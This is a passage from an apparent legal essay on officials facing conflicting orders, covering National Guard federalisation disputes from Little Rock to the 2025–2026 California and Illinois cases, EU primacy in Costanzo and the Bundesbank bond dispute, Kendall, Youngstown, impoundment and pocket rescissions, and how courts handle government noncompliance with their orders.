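The ban in the last column is the Posse Comitatus Act, which Congress passed in 1878. It exempts cases that the Constitution or a statute expressly authorises.

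Title 32 service depends on cooperation between the federal government and the state. The President or the Defense Secretary asks for troops and the federal government pays for them, while the governor keeps command and can decline, as Virginia's governor did when the Pentagon asked for troops in Washington in June 2020. Legal problems can remain even when both executives agree. Tennessee's governor welcomed the use of his state's Guard in Memphis in 2025, but a state judge temporarily blocked it, according to WKNO's *Supreme Court rules against Trump in National Guard case* (2025). That ruling was on hold while the state appealed.

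Congress keeps the state and federal chains of command separate by relieving guardsmen of state service while they serve under Title 10. In *Perpich v. Department of Defense* (1990), the Supreme Court compared this to owning three hats, one civilian, one state and one federal, and wearing only one at a time. Minnesota's governor had objected to sending his Guard to train in Central America, and the Court unanimously held that he could not prevent it. An individual soldier therefore rarely has to weigh a governor's order against a president's. He needs to know whether he is in state or federal service, and any dispute is about whether somebody lawfully changed that status.

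If state and federal troops respond to the same disaster, the law allows one person, called a **dual-status commander**, to lead both forces, taking orders from the governor for the state troops and from the President for the federal ones. The two forces remain legally separate, and the commander must act in one capacity at a time. Since 2011 Congress has treated this as the usual arrangement when both forces support civilian authorities. Under the standard agreement between a governor and the Defense Department, a commander who thinks that orders from the two sides conflict, or that one of the orders is unlawful, must immediately tell both chains of command and should consult military lawyers from each.

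This is an unusually explicit answer for someone who receives conflicting orders, but it works only when the authorities already want to work together, because both the President and the governor must agree to the appointment. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Louisiana's governor refused such an arrangement, and state and federal forces operated side by side under separate commanders. When a president takes over the Guard against a governor's wishes, there is no shared commander to report the conflict to both.

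### Little Rock and Tuscaloosa

In September 1957 Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas sent the state's National Guard to Central High School in Little Rock, where nine Black students were about to enrol under a federal court's desegregation order. He claimed the troops would keep the peace, but he ordered them to keep the students out. After a federal judge ordered him to stop, he withdrew the troops, and a mob gathered at the school. President Dwight Eisenhower then took the Arkansas Guard into federal service and sent in the Army's 101st Airborne Division. Rose recounts in *Fatal ICE shooting could result in another messy battle for control* that the next day the same Guard unit that had turned the students away followed orders to protect them.

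The Supremacy Clause had supported the students' case throughout. Faubus's order violated the Constitution, and serving under state command did not make it lawful for a guardsman to carry it out. But the soldiers' behaviour changed because they got a new commander, who spared them from having to decide whether their governor had broken the law.

Six years later President John F. Kennedy federalised the Alabama Guard because Governor George Wallace was standing in a doorway of the state university to stop two Black students from registering. General Henry Graham of the Alabama Guard saluted Wallace and said it was his "sad duty" to ask him to step aside. Kennedy telegraphed Wallace that it was largely up to the governor how long the Guard stayed in federal service.

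### California, June 2025

In both of those cases the presidents were enforcing court orders. In June 2025 President Donald Trump took over the California Guard to protect federal immigration officers and buildings during protests in Los Angeles, against the wishes of Governor Gavin Newsom. He relied on section 12406 of Title 10, which allows a president to call up the Guard if there is an invasion or rebellion, if there is danger of one, or if he is "unable with the regular forces" to execute federal law.

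The statute requires the order to go "through the governors". On 7 June the Defense Secretary sent it to California's Adjutant General, the head of the state's Guard, with "Through: The Governor of California" in its title. Under state law, the Adjutant General is subordinate only to the governor. He handed command of the troops to the federal military and forwarded the papers to Governor Newsom.

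California sued on 9 June. Three days later Judge Charles Breyer ordered the administration to return the Guard to Newsom, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, immediately put his order on hold. On 19 June three of its judges unanimously kept the order on hold during the appeal. They rejected the administration's claim that no court could review the President's decision, but said they would ask only whether the decision reflected "a colorable assessment of the facts and law within a 'range of honest judgment'", meaning roughly an honest view with some support. The judges found enough support in the actions of protesters, who had thrown concrete at federal officers and used large dumpsters as a battering ram against a federal building.

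Their main precedent was *Martin v. Mott* (1827), about a militiaman who had refused to serve in the War of 1812 and argued that the legal conditions for calling him up did not exist. The Supreme Court upheld his fine because Congress had left that judgment to the President and the militia needed "prompt and unhesitating obedience". The decision is consistent with the one that held Captain Little liable for obeying a president less than 25 years earlier, because Congress had given the President discretion in Mott's case and, as Marshall read the Act, had withheld it in Little's. A soldier would still need some legal skill to tell the two situations apart.

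The judges also held that the order had probably gone "through" the governor, because the Adjutant General issues orders in the governor's name and so had acted as Newsom's agent when he complied. Even if this was wrong, they wrote, Newsom had "no power to veto or countermand" the President. The first argument should worry anyone who serves two authorities, because the judges treated the Adjutant General's prompt obedience to the President as the evidence that the governor had taken part.

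### Portland and Chicago

The June ruling was soon used to support other deployments. On Saturday 4 October a federal judge in Oregon, Karin Immergut, blocked the use of that state's Guard in Portland. The next day Trump ordered California guardsmen there instead, since he still commanded them. Immergut blocked that order the same evening, according to KIOS's *Behind the front lines of the legal battle against Trump's National Guard*. Within three weeks a different panel of the Ninth Circuit sided with Trump. It applied the June standard and faulted Immergut for discounting most of the evidence from the summer and giving too much weight to Trump's social media posts.

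Judge Jay Bybee objected to that standard in a statement that the Ninth Circuit released in December. He argued from the founding debates that judges should read the militia power together with the Constitution's clause on protecting states against domestic violence, and should defer less to a president who sends the Guard into a state that doesn't want it. He took no position on who should win in Oregon.

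The Illinois case reached the Supreme Court first. On 4 October Trump called up 300 members of the Illinois Guard, again under section 12406, and the next day he added guardsmen from Texas, whose governor supported him. A district judge barred him from federalising or deploying the troops. The Seventh Circuit, the appeals court in Chicago, let the troops stay in federal service but did not let Trump deploy them for the purpose he had called them up for.

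On 23 December the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Illinois* (2025) left the bar on deployment in place. By Just Security's count the vote was six to three. The majority reasoned as follows:

1. "Regular forces" in section 12406 probably means the regular military. The administration had argued that it meant civilian officers such as immigration agents.
2. A president must therefore be unable to execute the laws *with the military* before he can call up the Guard on this ground.
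3. That test probably makes sense only where the military could lawfully execute the laws, which the Posse Comitatus Act normally forbids.
4. The administration had named no statute that lifted the ban in Illinois. It relied on the President's inherent power to protect federal staff and property, but it had also long maintained that such protection isn't "executing the laws". If so, protection could hardly count as executing the laws under section 12406 either.

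The Court did not decide how far judges may review a president's findings of fact, which was the main issue in the California dispute.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result but would have stopped after the second step, because Trump had not yet determined that the military was unable to do the job. He feared that the majority's reasoning would stop a president from sending the Guard if a mob were about to storm a federal courthouse before regular troops could arrive. He also thought the decision might lead presidents to use the regular military more.

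Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, dissented. He first objected that the Court had raised the other reading of "regular forces" itself, after Illinois had accepted in the lower courts that the phrase meant civilian officers. He also thought the third step misunderstood ordinary English, since people say that a driver with a suspended licence is "unable" to drive to work. On the facts, he thought the violence against immigration officers around Chicago easily justified the President's decision. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented more narrowly. He would have ruled for the administration on the arguments the parties had originally made and left the larger questions for a case with full briefing.

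The third step is the weakest part of the majority's argument, because the statute doesn't mention the reason for a president's inability. But if a legal ban on using soldiers counts as inability, as in Alito's reading, the President is "unable" nearly all the time, and the condition restricts very little.

### The Ninth Circuit changes its answer

Breyer had meanwhile ruled against later orders that extended the California deployment. About 300 troops remained in federal service, and he found that Los Angeles had long been calm, according to JURIST's *Federal judge orders Trump to end California National Guard federalization*. Two days later the Ninth Circuit suspended the part of his order that returned control to Newsom. The administration stopped resisting after the Illinois ruling, and on 31 December the appeals court let Newsom regain control, as Bloomberg Law's *National Guard Troops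 in LA to Return to Newsom's Control* (2025) reported. Some guardsmen had spent more than six months under a command whose legality the courts had not finally settled.

The administration then tried to withdraw its appeals. In the State of California's *Plaintiffs appellees opposition to motion to dismiss* (2026), Newsom's lawyers objected that this would stop the Ninth Circuit from applying the Illinois decision and leave the lower courts without guidance. The court refused to allow the withdrawal. According to RedState's *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* (2026), it was concerned that parties could abandon an appeal to escape an unfavourable precedent and then raise the same arguments again.

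On 23 October 2026 the same three judges who had sided with Trump in June 2025 ruled against him by two to one. Judge Jennifer Sung wrote for herself and Judge Eric Miller, a Trump appointee. They followed the Supreme Court on "regular forces". They also rejected the claim of a rebellion, which in their view requires a violent, armed and organised uprising against the government as a whole. The Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* reports that they found the President's assessment outside the range of honest judgment, even under the lenient standard of 2025. They held that he had exceeded the statute and intruded on Congress's power to call out the militia.

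The majority also found a violation of the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution doesn't give to the federal government. The *Amicus Brief by 21 Sitting Members of the US Senate* (2025) had argued that the ban on commandeering state officers also limits section 12406. In practice, a state's protection depends mostly on the statute. If its conditions are met, the President may take command of state soldiers, which he could not constitutionally do with sheriffs. If they are not met, he is interfering with a force that belongs to the state.

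Fox LA's *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules* reports that Judge Mark Bennett dissented, saying the panel should not have decided an appeal that the administration wanted to drop. Courts usually do let a party withdraw. Still, the ruling helps the next adjutant general who receives such an order, who would otherwise have had to reconcile a deferential appeals court opinion from 2025 with a provisional Supreme Court decision that pointed the other way.

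His guidance is still incomplete. In *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, Somin (2026) calls the deployment "likely illegal" because the appeal concerned a preliminary order. Somin expects the ruling to have little immediate effect because the deployment had already ended. The administration can still ask a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court to review the decision. A president could also give the same order under the Insurrection Act, an older and broader statute. Kavanaugh reads the Illinois decision as not affecting that Act.

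### Costanzo and the officials of Milan

Everyone in these American cases accepted that the Supreme Court would have the last word. The European Union has no such agreed arbiter, and its treaties contain no supremacy clause. Its Court of Justice declared the primacy of EU law in *Costa v ENEL* (1964), reasoning that common rules would mean little if each member state could override them with a later statute. The member states endorsed that case law in a declaration attached to the Lisbon Treaty of 2007.

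The EU also takes the approach to officials that Breyer described in his *Printz* dissent. It has a small administration and relies on national and local authorities to carry out its law. *Fratelli Costanzo v Comune di Milano* (1989) shows how much this can require of them. Milan had invited bids to rebuild its football stadium for the 1990 World Cup. An Italian decree required authorities to exclude automatically any bid too far below the average, and the city excluded the building firm Costanzo. But an EU directive required authorities to let a bidder explain a suspiciously low price before rejecting the bid.

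The Court of Justice held that the city should have followed the directive instead of the decree, without waiting for a court to annul the decree. A firm suing a public authority could already rely on a clear and unconditional provision of a directive. The judges thought it would be contradictory to let the firm win by relying on such a provision while telling the authority that it had been right to ignore it.

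The argument is sound within its limits, and it gives officials a clearer rule than Captain Little had. But under that rule, a municipal clerk must do what American law leaves mostly to judges. A court that is unsure what EU law requires can refer the question to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, but an ordinary administrative office cannot. The clerk must therefore judge alone whether the directive is clear enough to override a statute that her own government expects her to apply. The Court of Justice has nevertheless kept to its position. In a 2018 case about an age limit for police recruits in Ireland, it held that a workplace tribunal must be able to set aside conflicting national law, although Irish law reserved that power to the High Court.

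### How the Bundesbank obeyed two courts

*Costanzo* gives national authorities a rule for conflicts between national law and EU law, but it is less help when the country's highest court denies that the EU measure is valid law. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepts the primacy of EU law only within the powers that Germany has transferred to the EU, and it claims the right to check whether EU institutions have stayed within those powers. The Court of Justice maintains that it alone can declare an EU act invalid.

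The two claims came into conflict over a bond programme. In 2015 the European Central Bank (ECB) began buying government bonds on a large scale to raise inflation, with the national central banks making most of the purchases. Critics in Germany complained to the Constitutional Court that the ECB was making economic policy, which the treaties leave to the member states. The German judges referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice, which upheld the programme in *Weiss* (2018).

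On 5 May 2020 the German court refused, by seven votes to one, to follow that judgment. It called the reasoning incomprehensible and held that the Luxembourg court had itself exceeded its powers. It found that the European Central Bank (ECB) had not shown that it had weighed the programme's aim against the side effects on savers, house prices and public debt. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, would have to stop taking part after three months unless the ECB's Governing Council showed that the programme was proportionate.

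The Bundesbank had to obey the Constitutional Court because it was a German public body. But it also belonged to the European System of Central Banks, so it had to follow the instructions of the European Central Bank (ECB), and the treaties forbade it to take instructions from national bodies. If it stopped buying bonds, the ECB could sue it in the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which would have regarded obeying the German court as unlawful. If it kept buying without the explanation the German court required, that court would have regarded this as unlawful too and could order enforcement.

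Only the European Central Bank could meet the German condition, but it did not consider itself answerable to a national court, so it gave the explanation without addressing it to the judges. The Governing Council discussed the proportionality of its bond purchases at its June meeting and published an account of the discussion. It also allowed the Bundesbank to pass unpublished documents to the German government and parliament. The finance ministry concluded that the condition was met, and on 2 July a large majority in the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, agreed. The Bundesbank had kept buying bonds during the three months, as the judgment allowed, and continued afterwards.

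The solution was possible because the German judges had set a future deadline and asked for an explanation, which the European bank could give without changing its policy. If they had ordered the Bundesbank to stop buying that day, it would have had no lawful way to satisfy both sides. The Bundesbank also had an advantage that few officials with conflicting orders have, because it held a seat on the Governing Council and could pass documents between institutions that would not deal with each other directly.

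The complainants asked the Constitutional Court to enforce its judgment, arguing that the explanation was inadequate. The court refused in April 2021. Two months later the European Commission, which polices compliance with EU law, opened proceedings against Germany for violating the principle of primacy. It closed them in December 2021, after the German government formally recognised primacy and promised to use all available means to prevent a repetition. Those means are limited because the government cannot give orders to the Constitutional Court.

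## What if the legislature, the executive and the courts disagree?

In the United States federal government, Congress, the President and the courts all direct the same agencies, but none is superior to the others. An official can therefore have a duty under a statute, receive a White House instruction not to perform it, and then receive a court order to perform it.

### The debt that a president could not cancel

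In the 1830s a Postmaster General granted extra allowances to Stockton and Stokes, a mail contractor. His successor, Amos Kendall, removed the allowances from the firm's accounts and withheld a large sum, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kendall v. United States ex Rel. Stokes* (1838). The contractors petitioned Congress, which passed an act in 1836 that had the Solicitor of the Treasury decide the amount and required the Postmaster General to credit them with it. Kendall credited only part of the award.

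The contractors asked the Circuit Court of the District of Columbia for a writ of mandamus, which commands an officer to perform a legal duty. In *United States ex rel. Stokes et al. v. Kendall* (1837), the judges said they could issue one only if an act of Congress required the duty, the duty was "ministerial" (the law leaves the officer no choice about how to perform it), and someone had a clear right to its performance and no other specific remedy.

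Kendall's lawyers replied that he answered to the President alone, because the Constitution makes the President responsible for seeing that the laws are faithfully executed. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this in 1838, reasoning that a duty to have the laws executed cannot include a power to forbid their execution. Otherwise the President would have a "dispensing power", a power to excuse people from obeying statutes. Kendall only had to enter a sum that somebody else had already set, so neither he nor the President had anything to decide.

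The ruling was narrower than it sounds. President Andrew Jackson hadn't ordered Kendall to withhold the money; when the contractors appealed to him, he referred them back to Congress. Where a statute leaves an officer some discretion, the President can still tell him how to use it. Three justices dissented because they doubted that the Washington court could issue such writs.

Kendall fared better than Captain Little had. The contractors later sued him personally, but in 1845 the Supreme Court refused them damages because it considered his original decision on the allowances an honest error of judgment.

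### Jackson's three categories

Few statutes define a duty as exactly as the one Kendall disobeyed. For less clear cases, American lawyers use a test that Justice Robert Jackson proposed in 1952, when the Supreme Court ruled on President Harry Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Steelworkers had announced a strike during the Korean War, and Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over the mills. Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* explains that Truman could instead have ordered the strikers back to work for eighty days under the Taft–Hartley Act, which Congress had passed over his veto. The Court held the seizure unlawful by six votes to three.

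Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, agreed with the result but wrote separately. He had been Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general, and he admitted that advising a president had probably shaped his views more than the usual legal materials had. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* summarises his test:

1. A president who acts with Congress's express or implied authorisation has the most power he can have.
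2. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in a "zone of twilight", where both branches may have authority.
3. If he acts against Congress's expressed or implied will, his power is "at its lowest ebb". He can then win only if the Constitution gives him the matter and Congress may not interfere.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had already passed laws on when the government could take over private property, and Truman hadn't followed the procedures in any of them. Little's case belongs in that category too, on Marshall's reading of the Act.

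An official can use Jackson's test to rank a presidential order against a statute without deciding how urgent or wise the order is. But he must first choose a category, which often means interpreting Congress's silence. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court upheld a president's suspension of private claims against Iran partly because Congress had long tolerated similar settlements. Someone else could have read the same silence as leaving the matter in the twilight zone. Open Casebook's *Youngstown v. Sawyer* quotes Jackson calling his own grouping "somewhat over-simplified".

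The test gives hardly any guidance in the middle category. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *Supreme Court Opinions October Term 1951* notes that the outcome there depends on events and on the legal theory of the time, and an official can look up neither. Even in the third category, courts sometimes side with the President over the statute. Congress had required the State Department to let Americans born in Jerusalem list "Israel" as their place of birth in their passports. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Court struck down that requirement because only the President may recognise foreign governments and their territory.

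### Money that Congress appropriated and the White House withheld

Spending ought to be an easy case for Jackson's test, since the Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only under a law that Congress has passed. Presidents have nonetheless argued that such a law sets a maximum but doesn't oblige them to spend. Refusing to spend appropriated money is called impoundment. Richard Nixon impounded so much that Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act in 1974.

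Under the Act, a president who wants to cancel funds must send Congress a request called a rescission proposal. He may withhold the money for 45 days while Congress considers it, and must then release it unless Congress has passed a bill approving the cut. He may also delay spending for a few reasons, such as saving money through greater efficiency, but not because he dislikes the programme. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), an audit agency that works for Congress, reviews these proposals and delays, and its head can sue for the money's release.

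The pressures on an agency's budget officer don't match this legal ranking. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) releases appropriated money to agencies in instalments. Under the Antideficiency Act, an official who spends more than OMB has released faces discipline, and prosecution if she did it wilfully. The Impoundment Control Act has no penalty for an official who withholds money unlawfully. A budget officer who is unsure which instruction is valid is therefore much safer leaving the money unspent.

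The first large dispute of Donald Trump's second term began when he froze foreign aid in early 2025. A district judge in Washington, Amir Ali, ordered payments to resume. When the money didn't arrive, he set a deadline for paying about $2 billion for work that aid groups and companies had already finished. In March 2025 the Supreme Court voted five to four not to block his order. Like Stockton and Stokes, the claimants had done the work, and the sums were known.

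Claims to money that the government hadn't yet committed were less successful. In late August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid that would expire on 30 September, before the 45 days were over. Lawyers call this a "pocket rescission", and no president had tried one for nearly fifty years, according to Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*. Ali ordered the administration to commit the money. The Supreme Court suspended his order for about $4 billion of it, and the funds lapsed.

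The justices explained in a brief unsigned order that they gave weight to the President's authority over foreign affairs and thought the administration had made a strong argument that private groups cannot sue to enforce the Impoundment Control Act (Scholtes, Dumay and Cheney, 2026, *Barrage of lawsuits targets Trump's funding cancellation*). They did not decide whether a pocket rescission is lawful. But a temporary order that lasts past the money's expiry date effectively decides whether the people waiting for it get paid.

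Trump repeated the tactic with domestic spending on 25 September 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended and with the House away until after the November election. He proposed to cancel about $810 million in 11 accounts. Of this, $567 million was for programmes serving refugees, asylum seekers and other non-citizens, according to NEPM's *What to know about the $810 million in spending canceled* (2026). Smaller amounts would have paid for language teaching and a Justice Department team that calms racial tensions.

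GAO concluded four days later that the Act did not let the President withhold the money past its expiry date. OMB's director, Russell Vought, accused GAO of being "hyper partisan" (Steptoe, *The Topline*, 2026). On 30 September Judge Jia Cobb temporarily delayed the expiry of $56 million for housing support. California and six other states challenged the whole cancellation in San Francisco (Berg, *States Sue Trump Over 'Theft' Of $810M Congressional Funds*, 2026). At the start of October the legality of pocket rescissions was still undecided. A Republican senator had blocked an attempt to pass a bill that would have nullified this rescission and banned rescission requests within 90 days of the funds' expiry.

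The foreign-affairs argument from 2025 does little to help the administration in this dispute. The argument about who can sue applies as well here as it did then, which may be why the states also rely on the Constitution and the spending bills. If only the head of GAO could sue under the Act, nobody could use the Act to stop a pocket rescission in time, because he must first notify Congress and wait 25 days.

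Agencies have also cancelled grants they had already awarded. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration go ahead with cancelling $783 million in medical research grants, largely because it thought claims for grant money belonged in a specialised court for contract claims against the government. The states had more success against a clause in OMB's regulations that lets an agency end a grant that no longer serves its priorities. The administration had used that clause to stop billions of dollars in payments. In July 2026 Judge Indira Talwani gave the states a final judgment in her court. Larson reports in *States win suit over Trump administration termination of grants* that she held an agency may set new priorities for future grants but cannot apply them to money it has already awarded.

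### Who has the last word on what the law means?

John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said he expected the courts to have the final word on the cancelled $810 million. Most American lawyers would agree. They accept **judicial supremacy**, the view that the Supreme Court's interpretation of the Constitution binds every other official. On the rival view, **departmentalism**, each branch interprets the Constitution for itself when performing its own duties.

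The Court made its strongest claim to supremacy in *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958). After the violence at Central High School, the Little Rock school board asked to postpone desegregation for two and a half years. Arkansas's governor and legislature maintained that *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools, did not bind them, since Arkansas had not been a party to it. All nine justices signed an opinion rejecting both positions. They reasoned that the Constitution is the supreme law of the land and that *Marbury* had made it the judges' task to say what the law is, so the interpretation in *Brown* was itself supreme law.

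The second half of that argument is questionable. *Marbury* shows that judges may interpret the Constitution when they decide a case. It doesn't follow that their interpretation has the same rank as the Constitution, particularly since the Court sometimes overrules itself.

A better argument for judicial supremacy is that law has to settle disputes as well as decide them correctly. If Congress believes the Constitution forbids impoundment and the President believes it doesn't, a budget officer can't obey both, and neither branch has any reason to give way. A court that hears both sides and publishes its reasons can end the dispute, and everyone else can plan around the result. Otherwise, each branch judges its own case. *Cooper* concerned state officials, but the Court applied the same principle to a president in *United States v. Nixon* (1974), which required Nixon to hand over his White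 House tapes. Colorado Lawyer's *No One Is Above the Law* describes that ruling as closing the last exception.

Departmentalists start from the oath of office. Presidents and members of Congress swear to uphold the Constitution, and Marshall used the judges' oath in *Marbury* to explain why judges could not apply an unconstitutional statute. The Court can also be disastrously wrong, as it was in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), when it held that Black Americans could not be citizens. Abraham Lincoln accepted that the judgment bound the parties, but he warned that if one lawsuit could fix national policy for good, the people would no longer be their own rulers. In 1862 his attorney general was asked whether a Black captain could lawfully command a coastal ship, and advised that free Black people born in the United States were citizens.

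The argument from the oath is persuasive about general policy, where Congress and the President have to act on some view of the Constitution before any court has ruled. It is a much weaker reason for disobeying a judgment, and Lincoln didn't use it that way. Vice President JD Vance blurred this difference in February 2025 when he wrote, "Judges aren't allowed to control the executive's legitimate power." The Washington Monthly replied that judges have to decide whether a power is legitimate.

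Under both judicial supremacy and Lincoln's version of departmentalism, an official obeys a judgment in a case to which her agency was a party. The two theories differ when the courts have ruled only in somebody else's case. A departmentalist would then let her follow the President's interpretation of the law, as a 2025 executive order already requires executive branch employees to do.

### What makes a court order different

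Statutes and presidential policies apply to whole classes of people, who have to work out whether they are covered. A federal injunction names the parties it binds and must describe in reasonable detail what they have to do or stop doing. It also binds their officers and employees, and anyone who knowingly helps them disobey. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025) the Supreme Court held that injunctions should normally go no further than the plaintiffs need. An agency may therefore have to keep paying a grant to a state that sued while lawfully refusing the same grant to a neighboring state that didn't.

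The addressee must also obey the order until the court lifts it or a higher court suspends or reverses it, even if he is sure it is wrong. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court applied this rule to Martin Luther King Jr. and other ministers, who had led civil rights marches in defiance of an Alabama judge's injunction without first asking a court to lift it. The Court upheld their convictions for contempt, the offence of disobeying a court. Two years later it struck down the parade ordinance behind the injunction, but the contempt convictions still stood.

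The rule seems harsh on the marchers, who had good reason to distrust Alabama's courts. It is much easier to defend when applied to a government agency, which has staff lawyers and can ask for an emergency stay within hours.

An official who carries out a court order is generally safe from liability even if a higher court later reverses it, unlike Little, who had to pay damages for obeying the President. So he doesn't have to predict how an appeal will end, unless another court has ordered the opposite. His duty under the order is about as definite as Kendall's was under the 1836 act.

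### Contempt findings without penalties

A judge can punish contempt with fines or prison, but when the order is against the government, the people who would collect the fine or make the arrest are government employees. In *The Endgame of Administrative Law* (2018), Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo gave the first general account of how judges respond when the federal government disobeys their orders. He reviewed thousands of court opinions, most importantly from district courts, along with docket sheets, briefs and archives, and interviewed people who had been involved.

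One study found that judges are quite willing to declare an agency or an official in contempt. An earlier draft of the study, described in The Regulatory Review's *Achieving Agency Compliance* (2017), identified more than 80 opinions with such findings but only 12 cases in which a judge tried to fine an agency. Appeals courts consistently blocked the fines. One difficulty is sovereign immunity, the principle that nobody can sue the government without its consent. Congress has consented to suits that ask agencies to act, but not generally to suits for money damages, and lawyers disagree about whether a contempt fine counts as damages.

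Higher courts have also avoided ruling that such penalties are unavailable, so agencies cannot be sure that a fine will be overturned. In 1951, for example, a court held several officials in contempt during a dispute over a shipping company, including Secretary Sawyer, who seized the steel mills a year later. According to the Cato Institute, the Supreme Court's majority found grounds to delay enforcement, and the parties settled. Jackson alone objected, saying that the example of high officials in contempt "is not wholesome" and that delay would make it worse.

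Parrillo nevertheless concluded that the shame of a contempt finding deters officials considerably, though imperfectly. But shame works only on officials who care what judges think of them, and his evidence comes from earlier administrations. Legal scholars and former judges told the Associated Press in 2026 that previous administrations generally apologised when a judge confronted them, while the current Justice Department has sometimes been combative. That could weaken the deterrent effect of contempt findings, the one part of the system that Parrillo found to be working.

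Judges are now testing whether they can go further. Prosecutors and the U.S. Marshals Service, which enforces court orders, both belong to the executive branch. NationofChange's *Trump administration defies one in three court orders, undermining rule of law* (2025) points out that the President might order the marshals not to act against his own officials.

In a Chicago case against people who protested immigration enforcement, Judge April Perry has been investigating whether federal prosecutors misled her. The Justice Department claims that only it can prosecute its own lawyers for contempt. According to Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Showdown This Week*, the conservative law professor William Baude advised Perry that judges may appoint and supervise outside prosecutors. He cited a 1987 Supreme Court decision and a long history of such appointments, and argued that the executive would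 have a conflict of interest in supervising inquiries into its own contempt. Perry had not ruled by early December 2026. In Washington, an appeals court has repeatedly obstructed Judge James Boasberg's contempt inquiry into deportation flights to El Salvador.

### How often does the government disobey?

The best recent count for disputes about policy comes from the Associated Press. Its reporters started with cases compiled by nonpartisan watchdog groups, searched the news for others and checked each against the court records. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (2026) gives the results for the first 15 months of Trump's second term. District judges found the administration in violation of an order in at least 31 lawsuits, about one in eight of those in which a court had at least temporarily blocked its actions. Officials eventually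 backed down in about a third of the 31.

The administration replied that higher courts had overturned unlawful rulings. In 15 of the 31 cases, an appeals court or the Supreme Court did allow the underlying policy, limit what the district judge could do about the disobedience, or both. A conservative lawyer told the reporters that officials were "generally complying, appealing and winning". But under *Walker*, a party that expects to win on appeal must still obey the order in the meantime. The higher courts' rulings are therefore good evidence that some of the orders were mistaken, but much weaker evidence that the administration complied with them.

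Comparisons with earlier presidents are less reliable. Scholars and former judges could recall at most a few violations in a whole presidential term, but nobody seems to have searched those years in the same way. There are also more opportunities for violations now. The Associated Press counted more than 700 lawsuits against the administration in the spring, and *Milestone Crossed* (Goodman, 2026) reported in November that the total had reached 1,000.

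Counts of disobedience differ mainly because their definitions differ. In July 2025 the Washington Post counted 57 cases among 165 adverse rulings, about a third, but included cases in which officials had misrepresented facts or failed to produce documents. Just Security's *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) listed 26 cases by that November, including some in which judges had only voiced concern.

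Much of the disagreement is about conduct that falls short of open defiance. The law professors Daniel Deacon and Leah Litman call it "legalistic noncompliance". Lawfare's *The Chaos and Cruelty of DVD v. DHS* describes it as delaying, finding loopholes through very technical readings, and pleading confusion when something goes wrong. In one case, Judge William Smith had forbidden the Department of Homeland Security to make states help with immigration enforcement as a condition of receiving disaster money. The department kept the condition in some grants and added that it would apply if a higher court overturned his order. Smith called this "ham-handed" and found that it violated the order. A budget officer who received the revised grant terms could easily have thought that the terms complied with it.

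There are far more violations in individual immigration cases, where detainees petition for habeas corpus, asking a judge to review whether the government may hold them. Roberts, Pompilio and Patja (2026), in *Katherine Pompilio on Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases*, gave a total of more than 350 cases in April. Pompilio explains in *Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases* that her team used an AI model to write programs that searched the dockets available in a public archive. Human analysts then checked that a judge had found a violation of a specific order in each case. The tracker counts a case once even if officials broke several orders in it, and it leaves out conduct that merely angered the judge.

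That is a small share of the more than 97,000 such petitions that detainees had filed by late 2026 (Vladeck, *266. The Attorney General Jumps the Shark (Again)*). But the tracker probably misses many violations, because it depends on a judge noticing and recording them. When New Jersey judge Michael Farbiarz made the government search its own files, it reported more than 50 violations in 547 cases over about two months. They included 17 transfers of detainees out of the state that judges had forbidden and 12 missed deadlines for bond hearings (Davis Vanguard, *Federal Judges Confront DOJ's Growing Noncompliance Amid Mass Deportation Push*, 2026).

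The Justice Department official who reported these violations expressed regret and said they were unintentional and the number of cases had overwhelmed his staff. If so, a contempt finding would have done little good, since the officers who moved the detainees may never have seen the orders. Parrillo (2019) found that judges in such cases mainly lack information about why an agency is falling short and whether it could do more. Farbiarz accordingly asked for a detailed plan to prevent further violations.

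A judge in Oregon, Mustafa Kasubhai, had less reason to accept an innocent explanation. He had barred immigration officers from making certain arrests without a warrant unless they first judged the person likely to escape. He found that they had kept making such arrests without that assessment, and that one officer had lied in an official report to make an arrest look lawful. IBTimes UK's *Federal Judge Rules ICE Agents Are 'Willing to Lie'* reports that he stopped presuming the agency had acted properly and demanded its arrest records and body-camera footage. He also ordered the agency to repeat his instructions to the relevant employees every 30 days.

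## Who settles a dispute between two agencies?

Few disputes between agencies of the same government reach a judge. The agencies usually settle them privately, or a more senior official in the executive branch does. In the United States, that official is often the Attorney General. A 2025 presidential order made the Attorney General's interpretation of the law binding on every executive branch employee.

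### Why two agencies have power over the same matter

Some overlaps are accidents of history. On the same day in 1906, Congress passed a law on meat inspection and another on food and drugs, and the Department of Agriculture administered both. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the food and drug law, left the department in 1940. The FDA therefore oversees frozen cheese pizza, while the Department of Agriculture oversees frozen pepperoni pizza, and a factory that makes both kinds has to satisfy both agencies.

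Other overlaps come from compromises in Congress. In 1972 the House of Representatives wanted the Army Corps of Engineers to issue permits for dumping dredged and fill material in American waters, and the Senate preferred the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The final act lets the Corps issue the permits and the EPA veto the sites.

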